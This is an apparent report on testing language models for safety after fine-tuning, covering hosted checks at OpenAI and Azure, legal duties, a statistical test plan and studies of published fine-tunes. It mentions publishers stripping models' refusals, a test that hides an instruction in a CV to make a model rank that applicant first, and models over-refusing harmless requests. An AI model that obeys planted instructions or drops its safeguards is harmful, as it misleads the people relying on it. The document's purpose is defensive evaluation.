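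The scan can also block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked for help on a Microsoft forum after the scan rejected a file for violence. Her organization said it needed the violent examples to build a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. It already had permission to change Azure's content filters, but that permission did not apply to the scan. The scan could block customers building safety systems even though Microsoft's code of conduct allows them to train on otherwise forbidden content.

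The recruitment firm might run into this if it tried to restore its model's refusals, because a common way to do so is to add harmful requests to the training data, each paired with a refusal. Microsoft does not say whether its scan distinguishes a harmful request from a harmful reply.

OpenAI also rejects files, and the customer may not learn why. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a message saying that the file had too many examples that broke OpenAI's policies or tried to produce outputs that did. The customer had checked every entry with OpenAI's moderation tool, at a very strict setting, and it had flagged none. The thread gives only the customer's side, and the file may have contained something the tool doesn't look for. But the message does not identify the offending examples, so the customer cannot fix the data.

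### Testing the trained model

Once training ends, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content. OpenAI tests for a longer list of harms.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Harms tested | 13 categories, including hate, threats, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content, violence and propaganda | Violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness |
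| Pass mark | OpenAI sets one for each category | Microsoft sets it, and customers cannot change it |
| What the customer sees | Results of the checks, with any failed categories | Whether it can deploy the model, and any failed categories |
| If the model fails | OpenAI blocks it, and the customer can add training data and try again | Microsoft blocks it, does not charge for the training, and tells the customer to review the data |

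Both companies have offered fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 mini, so the same model trained on the same letters could be tested in thirteen categories at one and four at the other. A pass from either is a poor guide to what another host checks, so a customer of Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI would need to look up each of these points for that service.

The test's main strength is that it does not depend on the customer's skill, so a twelve-person firm with no safety specialist gets the same check as a bank. The GPT-4o-mini experiment by Fraser and colleagues offers some support for hosted safeguards, but it covered only one hosted model.

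Neither company's guide gives the pass marks as numbers. A fixed pass mark can also hide a large decline in safety. Suppose a provider blocks any model that gives harmful answers to more than 10% of its test requests. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues trained on school maths problems would pass at 7.6%, five times its original rate. The customer would learn only that the model had passed, unless the provider also reported the rates before and after fine-tuning.

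China's standard for filings is more informative because its pass marks are public and a model fails if it refuses too many acceptable questions. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft describes a test for excessive refusals, but customers would probably notice that problem themselves because it makes the product less useful.

The provider can change its safety test without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same settings, and the new model failed although the earlier one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was in the test. It is therefore useful to record the date of any pass that one relies on.

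These checks work best against accidents and careless customers, because a determined attacker can defeat both the screening and the tests, as *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) explains.

### Release and monitoring

If GPT-4.1 mini passes, the firm can deploy it. Azure offers automatic deployment for OpenAI's models, which puts the new model into service as soon as training succeeds. The firm should leave this option off, or keep the new model away from its clients until the firm has run its own tests.

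Once a model is in use, Azure's filters check both what users type and what the model answers. When they detect harmful content above a set level, they block the request and return an error naming the category. Customers can adjust these filters, according to Microsoft's guide to the default settings, but not the test before release. A model that barely passed the test might therefore reach users with weaker filters than the firm used in its own trials.

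OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends human oversight and the company's free moderation tool. OpenAI also runs its own checks, and can restrict individual users of a customer's product if they show suspicious activity involving biology or chemistry. No upstream developer could restrict users of the recruitment firm's downloaded model in this way.

The protection may be weaker for open-weight models on Azure. Microsoft's description of its safety evaluation names only GPT models, so Microsoft may not test fine-tuned versions of Llama or Qwen. Content filters may also be missing, because for some models in Azure's catalogue they run only if the customer uses certain APIs. Microsoft warns that going without the filters raises the risk of exposing users to harmful content. A new customer can probably fine-tune only open-weight models, and so would have to check whether Microsoft tests the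 model and whether the filters run.

### What the tests miss

The recruitment tool is most likely to cause harm by discriminating, and neither OpenAI's test nor Microsoft's is designed to detect that. OpenAI's hate category covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste, but not age. OpenAI treats hateful content about any other group as harassment, which it tests for only when the content includes violence or serious harm. Microsoft's category for hate and unfairness covers attacks and discriminatory language. A tool that ranked all applicants over fifty last but used polite language would produce neither, so it would probably pass both tests.

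The health chatbot that told a man with chest pain to rest could also pass Microsoft's test, because its answer was not violent, sexual or hateful and did not encourage self-harm. OpenAI has a category for advice that violates its policies, and that category might cover this answer. But a general test is unlikely to include enough questions about emergencies to show how a medical product handles them.

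Microsoft warns that the models on Azure, which were trained mainly on English text, perform worse in other languages. It gives a similar warning about its content filters and tells customers to test them for their own application. If the firm's letters were in Polish, a pass would be weaker evidence that the model behaved well in the language the clients use.

The tests also cover only the model, not the tool that the firm builds around it. OpenAI's customers can train a model to issue commands to other software, but the 13 categories describe harmful content, not harmful actions, so a model that sent rejection letters to the wrong people could pass every test. Microsoft tells customers to use a fine-tuned chat model with the same standing instructions it was trained with, because it may perform differently if they change. Microsoft's guides do not say whether the safety test uses those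 instructions.

A model fine-tuned on the letters may also repeat passages from them. It could reveal one applicant's health problems to an employer that never received that person's application. None of Microsoft's four categories covers this risk, and Microsoft makes customers responsible for removing personal information before training. OpenAI has two categories for sensitive data, but defines them only as data that violates its policies.

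### The recruitment firm's duties on a hosted model

Microsoft accepts responsibility for an entire finished product, such as its assistant Copilot. For Azure's AI services, Microsoft "shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning, and integration". That phrase doesn't assign specific tasks to either side, so the division has to be inferred from what each company does and what the code of conduct requires.

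| Duty | Downloaded open-weight model | GPT-4.1 mini on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Nobody else tests the changed model | Microsoft tests for four kinds of harm, and the contract requires the firm to test its application |
| Reduce risk | The firm can repair the weights, retrain or add filters | The firm can retrain while Azure allows it, or adjust the filters |
| Document | The firm can record every detail of its own training | The firm can record its data and the settings it chose, and depends on Microsoft for the rest |
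| Inform | The law and the licence determine what the firm must say | The contract also requires it to say when AI produced a result |
| Report incidents | The firm has no host to tell | The firm can report abuse to Microsoft, and must give users a way to report it |
| Pay for harm | The firm is liable | The firm is still liable, and another company may share the liability |

The firm's legal position in the EU changes less than the table might suggest. The firm will still be the provider of a high-risk system once the rules for such systems apply. Microsoft's test can add little to the firm's technical documentation, because the service saves only whether the model is deployable. The Commission might not treat the firm as the modifier under the separate rule for modified models, because the firm never controls the weights.

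Hosting the model with Microsoft should make it easier for the firm to get the AI Act's written agreement on information and technical help, because the firm has a contract with Microsoft and someone there to ask. But a firm of twelve people has little negotiating power and will probably have to accept Microsoft's standard documents.

If the tool injured someone, the firm that fine-tuned the model would be a defendant. It would be harder to decide which other company shared the liability, because Microsoft runs the training on Azure but OpenAI developed the model.

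The firm also depends on Microsoft's timetable. It can train GPT-4.1 mini until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned model until October. If training ends in April and the firm discovers in July that its model no longer refuses some harmful requests, it can add filters or change the instructions but cannot retrain the model. In October it has to replace the model and repeat its tests on the new one.

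Because of that dependence, the firm could also lose the AI Act's exemption for high-risk tools already on sale, which lasts only until the design changes significantly. The firm would have to change its tool whenever the provider retired the model it was built on, and a court or regulator could easily regard a new model as a significant change.

A firm could avoid these deadlines by using a service that trains an open-weight model and lets customers download the weights. It could then keep the model for as long as it liked and repair it when necessary. But after the download, the provider could no longer filter the model's answers or cut off access. Any tests the provider had run would apply only to the version it handed over, and if the firm trained the model further on its own computers, nobody else would check the result.

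## Testing a model again after fine-tuning

If the recruitment firm fine-tunes downloaded weights on its own computers, it has to plan its own safety test. Several organizations have published advice, all of it voluntary, but most of it leaves the firm to decide what to test and what result is good enough.

### What the guidance asks for

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) is for developers who build products on Llama. Google has a similar set of web pages, the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit. Model cards contain shorter safety notes. Recent examples are Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 4 31B and two cards for Muse Glimmer, one that Meta published with the model and one from NVIDIA. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 and a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of foundation models in January 2025.

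| Guidance | Does it ask for a test after fine-tuning? | How specific is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's guide for Llama | Yes, as the last step of fine-tuning | Lists kinds of test but no pass mark |
| Google's toolkit, older version | Yes | Tells developers to watch safety metrics after tuning |
| Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 4 | Not expressly | Encourages safeguards, and monitoring for bias during fine-tuning |
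| Meta's card for Muse Glimmer | Not expressly, but it asks for safety tests of each application | Recommends test sets built for the developer's own use |
| NVIDIA's card for Muse Glimmer | Yes, when a fine-tuned model becomes part of a system | Asks for data from the field of use, and tests of both the parts and the whole |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Yes | Suggests re-evaluating models fine-tuned from a third party's model, without giving a method |
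| NIST's draft on misuse | It mainly addresses the original developers | Deals with deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons |
| Partnership on AI's guidance | Yes, in support of the original provider | Suggests giving outside researchers controlled access |

Google gave the clearest reason for testing again. It warned that fine-tuning "can inadvertently cause safety regressions" and cited 2023 research by Qi and colleagues. The Gemma 4 card does not mention this risk.

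Meta gives the most detail on methods. It suggests combining automatic benchmarks, human raters and red-teaming, and improving the model until it does well on test cases not used in training. It also advises companies that fine-tune on personal data, as the recruitment firm does, to consider checking whether the model has memorized any of it. But Meta's evaluation step does not include running the same tests on the original model, so a developer could follow it without learning what fine-tuning changed.

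Meta's advice on which tests to use is not entirely consistent. *Developer use guide resources* argues for standardized safety tests and points to public benchmarks, whereas the Muse Glimmer card recommends building a dedicated test set. The recruitment firm needs both, because a public benchmark can show whether the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests in general, but it will contain few requests that a recruiter might make.

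A firm that ignores all this advice faces no direct penalty, but if its tool injured someone, the claimant's lawyer could point out that the original model's developer had told users to test.

### A test plan

The guidance has enough in common to form the basis of a plan. The recruitment firm could proceed like this:

1. Fix the tests before training. The firm collects 400 harmful requests from public benchmarks and writes down what counts as a failure. It also sets aside a second collection for a final check. Google gives similar advice about written instructions for a model, recommending that developers evaluate them on data they did not use to write them.
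2. Test the original model. Published results are no substitute. Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" for Gemma 4, but its card gives no rates for comparison.
3. Repeat the tests on the fine-tuned model, with the standing instructions, tools and settings that clients will use. The firm should run them once without filters, as China's filing test requires, to see what training did to the model, and once with filters to see what clients will get.
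4. Include harmless requests that sound harmful. Meta's example is a question about how a Ponzi scheme operates. A recruiter might ask how to word a rejection letter to a disabled applicant, and a model that refuses to help is less useful without being safer.
5. Add cases from the field of use. The list of harms that Meta recommends, from the industry group MLCommons, has 13 areas but none for unfair hiring. The firm could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. It could also hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank that applicant first.
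6. Have people check a sample of the results.
7. Set a release limit before seeing any results from the fine-tuned model. The firm might decide that the model may answer at most 4% of the harmful requests, and none of those about child abuse.
8. Test again after every change, including another round of training, new instructions or a compressed version of the weights.

If the firm's clients write in Polish, the test requests should be in Polish too. Meta warns that a model can write fluently in a language in which nobody has tested its safety.

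Automated tests can also fail without anyone noticing. According to Meta, when Muse Glimmer runs out of space while reasoning, it returns no answer and no error message. Software that looks for harmful content might count an empty reply as a refusal, so the firm running the tests should count empty replies separately.

Customers of a hosted service should check its terms before sending it hundreds of harmful requests. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions about promoting political beliefs. The researchers could not resolve the matter in time, so they dropped those questions and continued with the other 430.

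### Measuring a drop in refusals

Suppose the original model refuses 392 of the 400 harmful requests, or 98%, and the fine-tuned model refuses 364, or 91%. The drop is 7 percentage points, but another 400 requests of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. A rough 95% interval for the drop is:

drop ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of requests sent to each model. The part after the ± sign is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from about 4 to 10 points. The fine-tuned model almost certainly refuses fewer requests of this kind than the original, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

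This formula assumes that each model received a separate set of requests. The firm sent both models the same 400, so it can compare the answers request by request:

| | Fine-tuned model refuses | Fine-tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model refuses | 362 | 30 |
| Original model answers | 2 | 6 |

Fine-tuning changed the outcome for only 32 requests. It made the model answer 30 that the original had refused and refuse 2 that the original had answered. If b and c stand for those two numbers, the paired interval is:

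(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The drop is still 7 points, but the interval narrows slightly, to between 4.3 and 9.7 points.

Pairing helps more when both models answer many of the requests. Suppose the firm also tests 400 improper requests from recruiters. The original refuses 280 and the fine-tuned model refuses 260. The fine-tuned model answers 28 requests that the original refused, and refuses 8 that the original answered. The first formula gives an interval from −1.5 to 11.5 points, so fine-tuning might have made no difference. The paired formula gives 2.1 to 7.9 points, which is good evidence of a loss. Some requests are more likely than others to get an answer from any model, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison.

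The paired results also help the firm choose a fix. If most of the 30 newly answered requests concern age discrimination, the firm knows it needs training examples or a filter for that topic.

### What a perfect score can show

Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests. The chance that it answers none in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A firm that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

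If people sent the tool 10,000 harmful requests a year, a failure rate of 1% would mean 100 harmful answers. That may be tolerable for rude letters but not for instructions on making a weapon, so the most serious categories need more trials than the rest.

The firm's release limit needs a similar margin. A model that answers 8 of 400 harmful requests has an observed failure rate of 2%, but its true rate could be almost 4%. To be confident that the true rate is below 4%, the firm should therefore accept at most about 8 failures, compared with the 36 that the fine-tuned model had in the example. A limit of 16 failures, exactly 4% of the test, would be too high because the true rate could easily be above 4%.

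These calculations treat the test requests as a random sample of the requests people will send, which they rarely are. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* advises developers to choose cases that are likely to cause trouble, even if they are unusual. This is a good way to find weaknesses and compare two models, but the failure rate does not predict how often the tool will fail in use.

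### How much results vary between runs

Besides the choice of requests, randomness in the training and in the model's answers adds uncertainty. Fraser and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness in a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer collections, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 pairs from each collection, in versions without safety-related questions.

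The researchers trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested all 150 copies from their experiments on the 440 harmful requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Another language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request.

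Fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca substantially increased the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. That nine-point difference is larger than the seven-point drop in the recruitment firm's example.

Repeated tests of a single copy also gave different scores, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The researchers ran these tests at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into an answer). When they asked one fine-tuned Llama model for abuse aimed at Asian students, it rebuked the user in one answer and wrote the abuse in another.

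The recruitment firm should therefore be cautious about a single passing test. If it plans to release only one copy of its model, it must test that copy but does not need to measure how much other training runs would vary. If it trains again on the same letters with the same settings, the earlier pass does not apply to the new model.

The firm should also send each request several times. If the model gives a harmful answer to a request one time in five, a single attempt has a 20% chance of revealing this and five attempts have a 67% chance. However, sending 400 requests five times each does not give 2,000 independent trials, because answers to the same request tend to be similar.

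Testing at a temperature of zero gives more repeatable results but may miss harmful answers that clients will see. In the study, the Llama models' answers were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral's showed no clear difference. Google DeepMind and Meta recommend a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, which is higher than any setting tested.

The nine-point difference may not apply to the firm's model. It comes from a model with 1 billion parameters that fulfilled most harmful requests after fine-tuning, and the researchers did not study how results vary for large models. A model with a much lower failure rate will probably vary by fewer points. The firm could measure the variation by training its model two or three times with different seeds and testing each version.

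### What people should check

The software that judged the answers in the study scored 81% for agreement with human raters in its developers' own tests, on a measure that discounts agreement by chance. That is good, but some of its judgments could still be wrong. In the recruitment firm's example, people could read all 36 answers that the software marked as failures and 100 of the 364 that it marked as refusals. If 5 of those 100 turned out to be harmful answers, there would probably be about 18 among the 364. The failure rate would then be about 13.5% instead of 9%.

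People should also judge how harmful an answer is. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use at a family dinner, the fine-tuned Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, while the fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of crude insults. The software counted both as fulfilling the request. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, which a firm that only counted refusals would have recorded as an improvement, but some of its answers were abusive in ways the researchers had not seen from the original model.

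### After a failed test

The recruitment firm's model has a failure rate of 9%, well over its limit of 4%. The firm can retrain the model, add a filter, or decide not to release it.

The firm can retrain the model with examples of refusals added to the letters. In *Safety-Tuned Llamas* (2024), Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred such examples, about 3% of the training data, made models substantially safer. Too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so the firm also has to repeat its test on harmless requests. The models in that study had no earlier safety training, so the findings are less direct evidence about restoring refusals that a model has lost.

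The firm could also change how it trains. Stopping earlier may help with some models. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, further passes through the data made some models fulfil more harmful requests, while others stayed at the same raised level. Changing the training data may work better. When the researchers replaced the answers in Dolly and Alpaca with answers from the original Llama model, fine-tuning did much less damage. After one pass over the rewritten Dolly data, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original, though after further training it fulfilled slightly more.

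The recruitment firm could have the original model rewrite its letters before training on them. The study did not test this, and it might defeat the purpose. The firm wants the tool to adopt its clients' style, and a model trained on its own wording has little new to learn.

If retraining does not work, a filter can block harmful requests before they reach the model and harmful answers before they reach the client. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends filtering all inputs and outputs but warns that no single filter prevents every risk. Published scores are of limited help in choosing a filter because each one follows its own policy and is likely to do best on tests that match it, according to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the card for one of Meta's filters. The firm should therefore test the filter on its own requests, both harmful and harmless. If the filter caught 80% of the harmful answers, about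 7 of the 36 failures would remain, just within the limit.

The firm has to run the whole test again after each of these remedies, which gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. If that chance is 10% per attempt, a firm that retrains the model without making it any safer has a 41% chance of at least one pass in five attempts. This is why the firm set aside a second collection of requests, which it should use only once, on the version it intends to release.

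If that version fails too, the firm should not release it. It could instead build the tool on the original model, which refused 98% of the harmful requests, and put its style advice in written instructions. Google notes that instructions usually give less robust control over a model's output than fine-tuning, so the letters might sound less like the clients' own. The firm would still have to test how fairly this version ranks applicants, because the original model may also be biased.

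## What fine-tuners actually test and document

Few fine-tuners publish anything about safety, and nobody seems to have measured how many run tests like those in the recruitment firm's plan. Most of the evidence comes from model cards on Hugging Face, which are better evidence of documentation than of testing because publishers choose what to write in them. The rest comes from some researchers who have downloaded and tested published fine-tunes, and from a few companies that have disclosed what they did before a release.

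### What model cards mention

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed a snapshot of Hugging Face from 1 October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a model card. Using keyword searches, they found a training section in 74% of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17% and an evaluation section in 15%. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

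The share of publishers who reported a safety test was even lower than 15%, because evaluation sections that gave results mostly gave performance scores. The snapshot also predates ChatGPT, so few of those models had refusal behavior that fine-tuning could remove.

Risk sections have since become more common, but most of the new ones contain nothing substantive. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) counted 4,546 cards with risk-related sections in a 2022 snapshot and 64,116 in a 2024 snapshot, a fourteenfold increase. About 8% of these cards lacked risk information in 2022, and about 85% lacked anything substantive in 2024. The number of cards with content in those sections therefore only slightly more than doubled, from about 4,200 to 9,700.

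Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) apparently used the same 2024 data in *RiskRAG*, so their results are not independent confirmation. They found that 14% of 450,000 model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had risk text identical to text in a pool of 2,672 cards. Based on the two papers' combined figures, only about 2% of all the cards contained substantive risk information.

Automatic templates may explain much of this. Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had apparently generated 85% of the sections on environmental impact, and such tools could also add an empty heading for risks. A safety section copied from the original model's card may no longer be true after fine-tuning.

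The most popular models appear much better documented. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. All but two had a card, and 75% had what they call safety-specific fields. But they identified these fields by searching for safety-related keywords, so a one-line warning could count as much as a page of test results. They complain that many safety sections contain only a statement that the model may produce harmful content, with no named test or description of a failure.

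Their sample includes both original models from large developers and versions made by other people, and they do not report the two separately. They found that the developer's identity predicted the number of safety keywords in a model's card better than popularity did. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The recruitment firm would therefore get a more useful card from some developers than from others.

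How often model cards appear to report evaluations can depend heavily on the sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards, whereas Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15% of 32,111. Large samples consist mostly of obscure uploads. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a third of the models on Hugging Face had no card, and the median card was 238 words long. These studies give an unpublicized weekend project the same weight as a model from a company with thousands of users.

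Automatic measurement also introduces errors. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked about 98,000 models for the entries in a standard list of facts about an AI model. It found a safety risk assessment for 9.8% of them, which is close to the other large counts. But it found no statement of intended use for any model, which can't be right, since Liang and colleagues analysed many sections on uses. The method probably missed some safety assessments too.

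### Cards for fine-tuned models

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) provides the best count for this purpose because it covers only derivative models. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, collected 6,173 fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of added weights) built on six original models. They selected model cards containing keywords such as "LoRA", a fine-tuning method, or "refusal". They then used an AI model to judge whether each selected card explicitly documented the task, the training method, the data, and any safety-related intent or measures.

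| Original model | Derivatives | Task | Method | Training data | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1–2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 40% | 39% | 13% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3,353 | 56% | 62% | 24% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 132 | 77% | 80% | 43% | 9.1% |

These percentages are shares of all the derivatives collected, including those the filter removed. Of the 6,173 derivatives, 483 (7.8%) had a card that documented anything about safety. People who fine-tuned the largest model were about twice as likely to describe their task and method as people who fine-tuned the smallest ones, and three times as likely to name their data. Yet fewer than 10% of them documented safety. This suggests that general laziness about cards doesn't fully explain the missing safety documentation, although the largest model's group is small, at 132 models.

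The 7.8% figure probably overestimates the share of publishers who report a safety test. The AI judge checked for intent or measures, so a card could qualify without any test results, or even by announcing that the publisher had removed the model's refusals. Han and Takahashi selected 19 fine-tunes for closer study and listed a safety note for 11 of them. At least three of those notes record that the publisher removed refusals.

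Some errors go the other way. The keyword filter may have dropped cards that described safety in unusual words, and the judge, a small model, could misread a card. A person would need to read a random sample of a few hundred cards to determine how large these errors are.

A Hugging Face employee on Liang's team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models, so publishers may benefit from writing detailed cards. But the employee described models that others had already trained, and did not have to run a safety test first. Hugging Face's own user research, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write, and a fine-tuner that hasn't tested its model has little to put under limitations.

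### What happened when researchers tested published fine-tunes

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested 12 fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face. They chose popular versions of six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, excluding copies that were only compressed. The 12 models had more than 60,000 downloads between them in the previous month, but none of their pages included safety evaluation data.

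The researchers gave each model 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abusive text. They limited each answer to 50 tokens and used a classifier to count the toxic ones, meaning those that were abusive towards a group such as a religion or ethnicity.

| Fine-tuned model | Original | Apparent purpose | Toxic answers, original | Toxic answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moxoff-Phi3Mini-ORPO | Phi-3 mini | Unclear from its name | 3.5% | 10.0% |
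| SFT-D1_chosen-orca | Gemma 2B | Unclear from its name | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| chat_uncensored | Llama 2 7B | Removing refusals | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Chinese-Chat | Llama 3.1 8B | Better Chinese | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| customer-support | Gemma 2B | Customer service | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| abliterated | Gemma 2 2B | Removing refusals | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| SauerkrautLM | Llama 3.1 8B | Better German | 4.1% | 4.0% |

The other five models changed by less than one percentage point, and three of them improved. A user could not have guessed the results from what each model was trained for. On the 1,000 most provocative prompts, training for Chinese raised the share of toxic answers from 7.2% to 10.2%, while training for German lowered it to 5.7%. The researchers considered both differences credible, but they could not establish a difference for either model across all the prompts.

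Toxicity tests are a poor substitute for refusal tests. The publisher of the "abliterated" Gemma model set out to remove its refusals, yet the model still produced almost no toxic text. A fine-tuner that tested only for toxicity could therefore report an excellent score for a model that helps with malware.

Han and Takahashi ran a broader set of tests, using 15 public benchmarks that covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusals of harmless requests, and general ability. They compared each fine-tune's scores with those of the chat model from the same family. Seven published fine-tunes of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored on average 3.1 points worse on harmful requests. Han and Takahashi report an average of 4.9 points, but they include Meta's original base model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Four fine-tunes of a small Qwen model handled harmful requests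 no worse on average, but they refused more harmless ones.

The worst of the seven Llama fine-tunes, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored 14 points below the original on harmful requests and 30 points below it on cyberattacks. Its publisher had trained it on a content-safety dataset and said so on the model card. A dataset for recognizing harmful content contains a lot of it, and the model may have learned to produce that content instead of avoiding it. Vikhr-Instruct, which has no safety note on its card, scored 6 points better than the original. At least in this small group, a safety note on the card apparently doesn't indicate how the model will behave.

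These scores are only approximate. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and in a check on the versions Han and Takahashi had repaired, all three agreed on only about 22% of answers. The Llama fine-tune whose publisher had removed its refusals scored only 2 points below the original, which seems odd. Either the removal hardly worked or the tests didn't detect it. Uncertainty also comes from the choice of benchmark and judge, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied, and from random variation, which Fraser and colleagues measured.

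Publishers have also released many models tuned to reason step by step before they answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two such models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 6% to 22% for small chat models from the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers did not compare each reasoning model with the model it was tuned from, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. A third small reasoning model gave unsafe answers at about the same rate as the chat models, but its two results are based on usable answers to only 64% and 82% of the requests, so its true rate could be higher.

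In these tests, some published fine-tunes were much less safe than their originals, others were about as safe, and a few were safer. Nobody has tested a random sample, so the share in each group is unknown. Hawkins and colleagues chose popular models, while Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented ones and deliberately included some with their safeguards removed.

### Microsoft's missed test of WizardLM-2

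Microsoft requires its teams to test models for toxicity before releasing them, but in April 2024 researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published the WizardLM-2 family of models without doing so. The largest version was a fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 within hours. In a 16 April apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" the test. It added that it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process well.

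Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a news report in which an anonymous employee describes the rule. The employee said a Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication and tests whether the model will carry out harmful tasks, such as producing violent content. This account comes from a single source, but it is consistent with the team's apology.

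The removal came too late because several people had already downloaded the model and put copies back online, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that hosted models for customers, had also started offering it. The model's publisher had forgotten to run a safety test, but OctoAI, which had no part in the training, kept working with the model and published its own results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. OctoAI wanted customers for the model, so its test was not neutral.

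The episode is good evidence that at least one large company required a safety test for a fine-tuned model, regardless of who had built the original. But the requirement did not stop the upload. The team could not have skipped the test by accident if, for example, it had needed the board's approval to get access to Microsoft's Hugging Face account. A smaller company that forgot its test would probably never have noticed, since nobody else would have been checking.

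### Two retrainings of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China with 671 billion parameters, avoided questions on topics such as Chinese politics or gave official answers. In 2025, Microsoft and Perplexity, an American AI search company, each fine-tuned it to answer such questions, but they documented very different tests.

To make R1 1776, its version of DeepSeek R1, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on roughly 40,000 prompts about them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. According to Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, the company used human and AI judges to check whether the model still evaded questions on sensitive topics, with a test set of more than 1,000 examples. It also ran standard benchmarks to check whether the model was still good at mathematics and reasoning. The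 card reports no test of whether the model had become more willing to help with weapons, cybercrime or other harmful requests.

Perplexity tested the behavior it had set out to change and the things users would notice if they broke. It had more reason than most fine-tuners to test whether the model still refused harmful requests, because it had trained the model to stop refusing one class of questions, and this could have weakened other refusals too.

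Microsoft also aimed to make its version, MAI-DS-R1, safer. It trained the model on about 350,000 examples on topics with reported biases and another 110,000 examples about safety. The model's Hugging Face card, *MAI-DS-R1*, lists three sets of tests: general benchmarks, 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages, and 320 harmful requests from a public benchmark called HarmBench. The card also lists risks and unsuitable uses. One unsuitable use is supporting high-stakes decisions about people's finances, security or well-being, which might well cover the recruitment tool.

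Microsoft ran the tests on DeepSeek's original and Perplexity's version as well as its own. The model's page in Azure's catalogue, also from Microsoft, gives the figures:

| Test | DeepSeek R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked topics the model now answers | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Harmful requests it fulfils, all 320 | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Chemical and biological requests | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
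| Cybercrime requests | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Copyright requests | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Harmful content in the reasoning before the answer | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |

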